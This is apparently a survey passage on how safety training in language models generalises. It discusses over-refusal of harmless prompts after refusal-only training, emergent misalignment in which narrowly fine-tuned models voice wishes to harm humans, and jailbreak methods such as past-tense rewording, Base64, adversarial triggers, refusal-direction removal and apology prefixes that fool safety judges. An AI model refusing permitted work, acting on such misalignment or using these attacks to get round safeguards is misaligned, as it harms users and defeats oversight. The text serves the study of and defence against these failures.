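After four passes through the data completed by retries, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political requests. Its average rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although its safety training had covered only political persuasion. But refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74% (from 5 prompts to 185), so the drop in unsafe answers may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than safety spreading to unseen harms.

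Every training example in this run was a refusal, so a model could fit the data by learning to refuse political manipulation or by learning to refuse every request. The training loss did not penalise refusing everything, and a model that did so would also score very well on safety tests for malware or weapons.

The model did not adopt that rule completely, since it still answered 65 of the safe XSTest prompts. If every answer not judged unsafe counts as a refusal, signal detection gives a $d'$ of 2.69 before training and 2.35 after it, while $c$ fell from 0.71 to −1.82. These are approximations, because some safe answers are not refusals and the harmful and harmless prompts come from different benchmarks. Still, they show that the model became much more ready to refuse, with no sign that it got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

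The same doubt applies to the narrow Mistral models in the held-out category tests, whose over-refusal nobody measured.

### What harmless answers and boundary pairs repaired

López-Ávila and colleagues then added harmless prompts and trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour on them. When an outside model answered these prompts, the version trained on one-attempt refusals refused 15.20% of safe XSTest prompts. It refused 5.20% when the answers were the model's own and had been checked by WildGuard. For the version trained on borrowed refusals, the same change cut the rate from 25.20% to 4.40%. The outside answers had not gone through the same check, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the source from that of the checking.

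The repair also removed most of the apparent safety on other harms. The table shows results after 12 passes through the data. Rows for trained models show averages over two training runs, and the last column uses the same rough calculation of $d'$ as above.

| Training data | Political requests refused | Unsafe answers, other harms | XSTest refusals | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% | 2.69 |
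| Refusals only, completed by retries | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% | 2.34 |
| One-attempt refusals and the model's own harmless answers | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 2.70 |
| One-attempt refusals, outside harmless answers and harmless political prompts | 74.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 2.22 |

When over-refusal was low again, the model gave unsafe answers to 19% to 21% of requests about other harms, compared with 26% without training, so only a modest gain remained. $d'$ did not clearly improve in any row. The model still refused about three quarters of harmful political requests, so it had learned to refuse the harm it was trained on. The rows do not perfectly isolate the effect of the harmless answers, because the refusal-only run also used the retried prompts.

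The harmless political prompts in the last row came from boundary pairs, in which two requests share a subject but differ in intent. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful prompt is a request to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Whether a model should refuse the second request is a choice for whoever deploys it, and many assistants would reasonably write the argument.

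On 1,539 new pairs, a model trained only on one-attempt refusals refused 91.88% of the harmful prompts and 32.94% of the harmless ones. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts from boundary pairs to its training lowered these rates to 87.72% and 4.16%. The model lost about four points of correct refusals but answered nearly 29 points more of the harmless prompts. Both rates here measure refusals, so $d'$ can be validly calculated from them. It rises from 1.84 to 2.89, which means the model became better at distinguishing harmful political requests from harmless ones.

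That improvement was limited to the topic the data covered. In a separate comparison, boundary data cut refusals of the harmless political prompts from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the XSTest rate stayed at 13.2% and unsafe answers on other harms barely changed. The same data cut a DeepSeek model's refusals of harmless political prompts from 82.0% to 28.7%. Boundary pairs can therefore improve a model's judgement on a topic the developer has thought of, but a developer cannot write them for a harm nobody anticipated.

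To reduce refusals triggered by alarming words, the researchers also generated 11,955 harmless prompts of 18 types, such as questions about shooting in games or liquidating a company's assets. These prompts reduced over-refusal on XSTest. Their effect on harm is unclear because the paper reports fewer unsafe answers in its main text but more in a figure caption.

ThinkSafe did better on both measures, with an average harm rate of 5.6% and over-refusal of 1.2%. It trained the same model on a broad range of harmful prompts, along with the model's own answers to harmless ones. The studies differ in other ways, including training length and which parts of the model they adapted, but the comparison favours broad coverage over narrow training followed by repairs. López-Ávila and colleagues tested only political persuasion, mostly on one model, so the effects of training on another topic might spread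 further.

### How judge models distort the results

Judge models produced all of these harm and refusal rates, and they can misjudge answers that contain refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data were labelled harmless. A judge trained on such data can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety, even when harmful instructions follow it.

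Feng and colleagues tested whether safety classifiers miss harmful answers that contain a refusal. They inserted a refusal into 282 harmful answers without changing anything else. WildGuard flagged 67.4% of the original answers. An opening apology that declined the request changed its verdict to harmless on 37.7% of all 282, so it then caught only about 30%. Control sentences, including one about the capital of France, changed at most 0.7% of verdicts. Llama Guard 3 was less vulnerable, although it flagged only 62.4% of the original answers. At least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict on 6.4% of answers when placed at the start and 10.6% when placed at the end.

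This could make safety training look more effective than it is. A model trained on refusals may learn to apologise and then comply, and a judge may count that as an improvement. Feng and colleagues added each of the three refusal sentences in turn, and for 51.5% of the harmful answers, at least one of them changed WildGuard's label from compliance to refusal. A filter with this fault could also let an apology followed by propaganda into training data meant to contain refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard both as their filter and to measure political refusal, so their figures may count some such answers as refusals.

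Incoherent answers can make measured harm rates too high or too low. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice science questions and then gave them harmful requests. One version of Qwen3-4B replied mostly with single characters, and Llama Guard 3 judged many of these replies unsafe. The model's measured harm rate rose from 27.0% before training to 48.7% in the most accurate trained version, but some of that rise may reflect broken answers rather than harmful ones.

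A different judge could count the same replies as safe. The judging prompt in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) allows only two labels and defines "safe" to include answers with no usable information, which would cover gibberish, so the study adds a separate check for broken text. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives gibberish its own label. It also has a label for answers that avoid harmful instructions without explicitly refusing, which many other judges would count as safe.

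A model's refusal rate does not reliably measure how harmful it is, because refusal and harmlessness can move in opposite directions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this in a small Llama model trained on general instructions. Over successive passes through the data, its measured harm fell while its compliance with harmful requests rose.

Automated judges can differ widely from human labellers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 answers labelled by people. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless, so it would overstate the harm rate on that set by about 17%. General chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, and the weakest would report less than a tenth of the true rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,442 human-verified labels and found that standard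 judges substantially overestimated how often attacks succeeded.

Since judges can err in both directions, a second judge is useful mainly if it applies a different test. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) counts an answer as harmful only if it is coherent and Llama Guard labels it unsafe, then checks the main conclusions with a classifier that detects whether the answer carried out the harmful request.

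## What safety training changes inside the model

Training on one kind of harm made models safer on others, but harm rates alone don't show why. Suppose a model trained to refuse requests for harassment also refuses a request for a toxin. The training may have tied refusal to an internal signal of harm that both kinds of request set off. It may have taught the model a stock refusal that almost any suspicious request triggers. Or it may have shifted the model towards the general character of a well-meaning assistant, who would help with neither. These explanations lead to different predictions.

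| Explanation | A new kind of harm | A harmless question that resembles it | Behaviour other than refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal of harm | Refuses if the signal is strong enough | Answers | No change |
| Refusal reflex | Refuses if the request looks suspicious | Often refuses | No change |
| "Good assistant" character | Responds as that character would | Answers, unless the character is timid | Changes, including in stated values |

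More than one of them could be right. To separate them, researchers have started to measure and alter what happens inside models.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers (often thousands) that the next layer processes. Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

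To find a direction for harm, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts $H$ and a set of harmless prompts $B$, then subtract one average activation from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p)$$

Here $x(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$ at a chosen layer and token. Adding $r$ to the activations of another prompt, known as steering, shows what the direction does. Researchers can also remove it:

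$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In an invented case with only two numbers, let $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 6)$. The activation extends 6 units along the direction. Removal leaves $(-1.6, 1.2)$, which extends 0 units along it and is otherwise unchanged.

### A single direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and read the activations just after the user's request, at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. They compared candidate directions from different layers and tokens and kept the one that controlled refusal best.

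Removing the direction disabled most refusals. Llama 3 8B, for example, wrote an article falsely reporting that a US president was addicted to heroin. Adding the direction caused refusals of harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removal was less effective on Llama 2 when the model had its default system prompt. With the direction deleted from its weights, the 7-billion-parameter version complied with 22.6% of HarmBench requests under that prompt, compared with 79.9% without a system prompt.

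One direction controlled refusal of harmful instructions from four collections. This is consistent with the reflex explanation, but also with a shared signal of harm. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so subtracting the activations for one group from those for the other could not separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse.

Wollschläger and colleagues later showed that whole families of directions can control refusal, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal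 features that the different kinds of refusal share, while other features shape the style of each kind. Such a core would let refusal spread easily to new harms, but also to harmless requests.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token before the answer grouped by whether the model would refuse.

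Zhao and colleagues checked whether the harm and refusal signals have different functions by giving models a harmless request and asking whether it could cause harm. The models could answer only "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", although it makes models refuse direct requests. The second result is weaker evidence, because steering toward refusal might also make the word "No" more likely.

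Harm directions also varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did, which suggests that refusal is the more general signal.

A direction labelled "harm" can also pick up other properties of the prompts. For example, if harmful prompts tend to end without a full stop and harmless ones with one, the subtraction that produces the direction captures punctuation as well as harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the instruction's last token explained the harm direction's readings in 71 of 75 runs.

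### Signals for particular harms

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues reduced this problem by matching their prompts closely. One pair asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes. They built 100 pairs for each of 11 harm categories and another 100 from a mixture of all of them. Subtraction gave a direction $v_c$ for each category $c$ and a direction $v_g$ for harm in general. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

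$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

The remainder, $\tilde v_c$, is the category residual. If models had only a general signal of harm, the residual for harassment would contain the topic but none of its harmfulness, so adding it to a harmless request would not make the request seem harmful.

Park and colleagues added each residual to harmless requests in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and asked the models whether the requests could cause harm. The categories ranked in roughly the same order across the three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

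| Effect on harm judgements | Categories |
|---|---|
| Largest | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or close to none | Malware; economic harm; fraud; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

Harassment thus has a substantial harm signal of its own, while malware and fraud seem to trigger mainly the general one. Training on harassment alone might tie refusal partly to the harassment-specific signal, which would do little to make a model refuse malware requests. That could help explain why Del Pinal and colleagues' models trained only on harassment did poorly on cybercrime, but this is conjecture because Park and colleagues studied different models.

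A model can also recognize harm without refusing. In Qwen, adding the residual for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of them when asked directly. The residual for illegal activity raised the share judged harmful by just 5.1 points, yet the model refused 7.1%. Refusal also varied more between models than harm judgements did. The adult-content residual triggered the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. This may be because models learn what is harmful from similar pretraining text, while whether they refuse what they recognize as harmful depends on each developer's safety training.

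The specific and general signals still interact. A residual has no general component at the layer where the researchers add it, but most residuals strengthened the general signal in later layers more than random directions did. A narrow signal can therefore strengthen the general one, and refusal could extend this way to harms that training did not cover.

The strength of that route for a new harm is still unknown. Park and colleagues kept a pair of prompts only if the model refused the harmful one and answered the harmless one, so every direction reflects requests that the models already refused.

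### Weights that different harms share

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike activations, they stay the same from prompt to prompt. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues tested which weights a model needs to produce harmful answers. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model, estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers, and set the most important weights to zero, except any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

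The deleted weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Without them, Llama 3.1 8B's average harm score under an automatically optimised jailbreak fell from 0.281 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell less, from 0.425 to 0.239, when the attack filled the prompt with 256 examples of an assistant complying. Deleting random weights of similar size changed almost nothing.

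Weights identified from one category of harm also contributed to others. Deleting those identified from malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, even though Orgad and colleagues had screened out prompts that belonged to both malware and another category. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably but had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions.

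This supports a shared mechanism for producing harm, but not for recognising it. After the deletion, Llama still explained well why requests were harmful, scoring an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before. However, it judged 32% of harmless requests to be harmful, up from 2%, and refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%.

Extra refusals could explain the fall in harm, so Orgad and colleagues repeated the test with refusal disabled and the start of a harmful answer already written. The table shows the largest cut in harm score they achieved while losing at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions. In both columns, the answer begins with harmful text.

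| Model | Refusal intact | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 47.1% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.9% | 97.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, much of the effect of deleting the weights behind harmful answers depended on Olmo's ability to refuse. After DPO, the deletion worked almost as well with refusal disabled. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, these weights were not separable once refusal was disabled. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment first teaches a model to refuse and later concentrates its ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights, which makes that ability easier to remove.

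Training concentrated the machinery that produces harmful output but did not weaken it. With refusal disabled and no further weights deleted, Olmo's harm score was 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.64 after DPO and 0.62 at the end of training. The concentration also happened too late to explain the model's ordinary safety, which Latif and colleagues traced almost entirely to supervised fine-tuning.

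The cause of the change is also unclear. Half of Olmo 3's preference pairs came from the size rule, which is not based on harm. DPO may have helped in some other way, or the model may simply have needed more training. Orgad and colleagues call for a controlled experiment to settle this.

### Refusal as a fixed response

A model may need very little understanding to learn a refusal gate. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions. One version paired every harmful request with the same refusal, another paired every harmful request with the same fluent but unrelated sentence, and a third paired each with a safe answer written for that prompt.

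The model learned both fixed sentences equally fast. Within about 100 training steps, it reproduced each almost word for word, on the training prompts and on harmful prompts held out from training. The held-out prompts did not come from a held-out category of harm, so this result provides little evidence about new kinds of harm. But it shows that a model can learn to give a response to new harmful prompts even when the response contains nothing about harm.

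Something still has to trigger the reflex. The training mixture included ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, so the model had to use some feature to distinguish harmful requests from the rest, and an existing signal of harm would be enough. That signal could determine which prompts trigger the reflex, which then produces the wording of the response. The two explanations would then describe parts of one process.

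There is some evidence that models' activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts even before safety training. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, separated the two kinds of prompt with about 99.7% accuracy in the base version of Llama 3 8B. But the harmful prompts all came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the probe could have relied on differences in phrasing or topic.

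The model trained on fixed refusals refused 9.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and a model trained on explanatory answers refused 9.6%. If fixed refusals had taught the model only a reflex to refuse, it should have refused more safe prompts than the other model. Nine tenths of the training data was harmless, which probably prevented the near-blanket refusal that López-Ávila and colleagues saw when they trained on refusals alone.

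The wording affected how long safety lasted. Zhang and colleagues trained both models further on 7,473 mathematics problems. Refusals of AdvBench requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model with fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the model with explanations. They argue that a stock sentence is easy to learn and easy to overwrite because it has little connection to the rest of the model's language. The explanations also differed from the fixed refusals in length and content, so the experiment doesn't isolate which property made safety last longer.

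### Recognition that outlasts refusal

When a model refuses fewer harmful requests, it may have lost the ability to tell them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and comply anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B answered a request for bank-robbery instructions with a plan, while a version given the same amount of training on mathematics problems still refused.

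They fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. The table shows the median proportion of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests that remained, where 1 means no change.

| Fine-tuned versions | At the last token of the request | At the last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |

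At the end of the request, the probe for harm worked as well as before in every version of the model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the token just before the answer, the signal for harmful requests had moved closer to the signal for harmless ones. The two were less separated there in versions whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). Some of the loss was general, since a probe for request length also got worse at that token, but the harm probe's performance tracked refusal much more closely.

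The fine-tuning had therefore weakened the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, but left the recognition intact. A probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Cao and colleagues also took harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, so the probe could have learned to tell the datasets apart. The contrast between the two positions held on requests from other sources, although the probe was weaker on those requests from the start.

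If recognition of harm is already broad and durable, safety training would mainly need to connect it to a safe response. A model could then identify an unseen harm but still respond unsafely because that connection is missing.

### The assistant as a character

Training sometimes changes behaviour unrelated to refusal, which neither a signal nor a reflex easily explains. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code began to give answers expressing a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has similar effects.

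*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. A person who slips security flaws into someone's code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable.

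Training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the training prompts explicitly request it. This result fits this account especially well because writing insecure code on request is not evidence of malice.

The same reasoning can apply to training on safe answers. An answer that declines to help ruin a co-worker's reputation, and explains the damage it would do, is evidence of a considerate character who would also decline to fake a medical study. A bare apology is much weaker evidence of that character. This would explain the shift in stated ethics that Del Pinal and colleagues found after training on harassment alone, since their training answers included reasons. It could also explain some over-refusal, because many curt refusals fit a timid character as well as a good one.

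Character traits also seem to be represented in a model's activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) cites earlier findings that directions in these activations can control such traits and that training can shift a model along them. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, with no examples of assistant behaviour, and the assistant still picked up traits from characters it resembled.

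Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, caution that the persona account may describe the behaviour more than it explains it. They fine-tuned Qwen models on narrow data and compared activations before and after. Fine-tuning tended to shift the activations of training and test prompts in more similar directions when they had overlapped more beforehand. Behaviour might therefore spread between prompts because the model represents them similarly, without a persona being involved. That would also fit the held-out category tests, where safety carried over best between similar harms.

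Another of their results is hard to explain with a simple persona account. They trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a question site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. A good chemistry answer hardly suggests a malicious character, so some of the damage may be ordinary forgetting of earlier safety training.

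Zhao and colleagues suggest another possibility, that narrow fine-tuning disturbs a refusal signal shared by many domains. This could explain why a model starts to comply with harmful requests, but not why it produces statements about wanting to harm people in response to harmless ones.

The experiments on weights indicate that emergent misalignment is at least partly separate from the process that produces harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by deleting certain weights, and deleting weights found from one narrow domain often reduced the misalignment caused by another. Deleting the weights for harmful answers did not reduce it. A single mechanism for harm is therefore unlikely to explain both problems, and something like character could be part of the explanation. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

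### How much applies to synthetic feedback

Most of these findings come from finished chat models and do not isolate the effect of synthetic feedback. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models aligned by either supervised fine-tuning or preference training, including Llama 2 Chat, which relied heavily on human feedback. Because the direction appears under such different methods, it very probably appears after synthetic feedback too. The findings on category residuals are harder to generalize to models trained with synthetic feedback, because the link from harm to refusal varied across just three models and could depend on each model's training data.

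Olmo 3 and the fixed-refusal experiments offer more direct evidence. Olmo 3's preference pairs were synthetic, and the safe answers in the fixed-refusal experiments were either set phrases or text written by another model. Both show that machine-made training signals can change how a model handles harm internally. Neither included a matching model trained on human judgements, so they do not show whether human feedback would have had a different effect.

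Emergent misalignment is the least direct evidence, because it starts with a safety-trained model and makes its behaviour worse, and bad behaviour may spread more easily than good. To test that, researchers would need to train a helpful-only model to refuse one category of harm, then measure how well it recognises a held-out category and how strongly that recognition leads to refusal.

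## Known harms in unfamiliar wording, languages and tool use

A model may also recognise a harm that its safety training covered and still help with it. A model that refuses a plain request for malware may comply when the request is written in a cipher or in Latvian, or when it can look up a web page. Training on a wide range of harms does not rule out such failures, because only the wording, language or access to tools is new.

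### Why abilities reach further than refusals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes many jailbreaks to mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4, for instance, had learned to follow instructions in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Its safety training probably contained no such instructions, so it followed harmful ones too.

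Other attacks of this kind use ciphers, replace sensitive words with synonyms or ask for output in an unusual format. A separate weakness, competing objectives, arises when a prompt puts the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse, for example by giving it a character to play. Training on refusals in more formats could help with encoded requests, but it would not remove this conflict.

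Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since replaced. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 prompts adapted from the developers' safety tests, and on more than 96% of prompts overall. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could only infer what it lacked.

The same mismatch is likely with synthetic feedback, because generated prompts tend to resemble their seeds in wording and language as well as topic. Researchers continue to find unfamiliar forms of harmful request. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports safety failures when harmful requests are written as multiple-choice questions, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

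### Preference training and fine-tuning under attack

Attackers can also search automatically for a trigger, a string of often meaningless text that makes a model comply when added after a harmful request. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) studied triggers on 13 open models. Six had preference training for safety, two each from the Llama 2 Chat, Gemma and Starling families. Triggers found on Vicuna and Guanaco models, which had no such training, sometimes worked on similar models but barely raised harm rates in the six preference-trained models.

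Meade and colleagues then searched for triggers directly on individual models, including several they trained themselves. The last column shows how far the trigger raised the harm rate after 100 search steps.

| Model | Safety training | Source of the training signal | Rise in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference training | Human feedback | 0 points |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference training | AI feedback | 0 points |
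| SelfAlign-7B | Fine-tuning only | Model-written examples based on human guidelines | 40 points or more |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Fine-tuning only | Answers from Llama 2 Chat | 40 points or more |
| Small LLaMA, 1.3B | Fine-tuning only | Human comparisons (HH-RLHF) | 40 points or more |
| Small LLaMA, 1.3B | DPO | The same human comparisons | Similar to the fine-tuned version |

This weakness did not show up on five sets of harmful requests without triggers, where SelfAlign-7B and DistilLlama2-7B looked almost as safe as the preference-trained models.

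The attacks generalised better than the defences. On fine-tuned models, triggers found with 25 AdvBench requests also worked on 25 new AdvBench requests and on four other test sets, with topics including hate speech, tax fraud and vaccination. The effect was clearly weaker on only one set, drawn from HH-RLHF. The same string could defeat refusals for many harms, which fits the earlier evidence that different harms share a refusal mechanism.

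Starling learned from AI feedback and resisted the attack, which counts against any simple claim that synthetic feedback makes models fragile. But no two models in the study differ only in the source of their feedback. Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, which learned from human feedback, also differ from Starling in base model, data and the amount of human testing before release.

Even the advantage of preference training is uncertain. Only the two 1.3-billion-parameter models share both a base model and a dataset, and they were equally easy to break. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for DPO to work well.

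### Harmful requests in the past tense

Models can also fail when a harmful request is reworded in ordinary English. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt drew an unsafe answer. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for the reworded ones, and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 0% to 53%. With a different judge model, the GPT-4o figure was 65%.

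The number of attempts affects such figures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 10% and $k$ = 20, the chance of at least one success is already 88%. For GPT-4o, a single attempt succeeded on 57% of requests, so most of its weakness did not depend on repeated attempts. If every request had been equally vulnerable, 20 attempts would have succeeded on nearly all of them. They did not, so some requests must have been much harder to get through than others.

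Training a model against one kind of attack did little to protect it from another. Mazeika and colleagues trained a safer counterpart to Zephyr against automated attacks, but rewording harmful requests in the past tense raised the share it complied with from 23% to 98%. Future-tense wording worked less well on every model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only 5% of those requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that training data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that models may treat historical questions as harmless.

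On most models, the attack almost always worked for malware, fraud and economic harm, but less often for harassment and adult content. The researchers attribute this to more telling words in harassment and adult content. Park and colleagues found that, in other models, these two categories also had stronger harm signals of their own than malware and fraud did, which may also help explain the pattern.

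Training on examples of refusals taught the model to refuse past-tense requests, but it also had a drawback. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 reworded versions of half the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other half. They kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations.

| Refusals as a share of training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
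|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse reworded requests it had never seen, but once the attack stopped working, it also refused at least a fifth of borderline harmless prompts. The 2% mixture seems to give the best balance in the table between blocking the attack and accepting harmless prompts, though the attack still works for about a quarter of the harmful requests.

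### How newer models respond to rewording

Recent tests use different attacks, so they do not show whether the past-tense gap has closed. *PAST2HARM* (2026) adapts the past-tense attack to models that work with images. With a small number of attempts, it succeeded 26% of the time against GPT-Image-2, though defenses against some kinds of request held up well in any tense.

For text, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured the share of attempts that succeeded and counted an answer as harmful only if four of five judges agreed. Rewording requests to be more persuasive succeeded on 3.00% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. An adaptive search, which refines the wording after each reply, succeeded on 8.52%, 5.02% and 8.75% of attempts against the same models, respectively.

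These rates are far below GPT-4o's 57% on a single attempt, which suggests progress, although the attacks and judges differ. The jump between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also shows that a gain against one kind of rewording can disappear in a closely related model. Even at 7.63% per attempt, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 80% of the time if all requests were equally vulnerable, and less often if the failures cluster on a few requests.

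Open models can be easier to attack. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B on 38 harmful aims, giving another model four rounds to reword each one. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 15 of them, and all the successful attempts relied on role-play or appeals to authority.

### Safety training in one language, tested in others

Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote in 2024 that safety training tended to carry over between languages, in contrast to tenses. Later evidence supports this only in part. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani started with two Llama 3.1 models. Other developers had removed the models' refusals by deleting the refusal direction. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani then trained the models with DPO on synthetic pairs, in which the chosen answers were refusals from Llama 3.1 70B and the rejected answers were harmful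 text from an uncensored copy. The 14 harm categories were the same in all 12 European languages.

The table shows average harm rates. The low-resource languages, for which less text is available, are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
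| English | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training the 70B model only in English reduced the harm rate in low-resource languages 88% as much as training it in all twelve languages. The remaining harm rate varied by language, at 2.1% in Polish and 19.8% in Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough, but the English set had only a twelfth as many pairs as the twelve-language set, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data.

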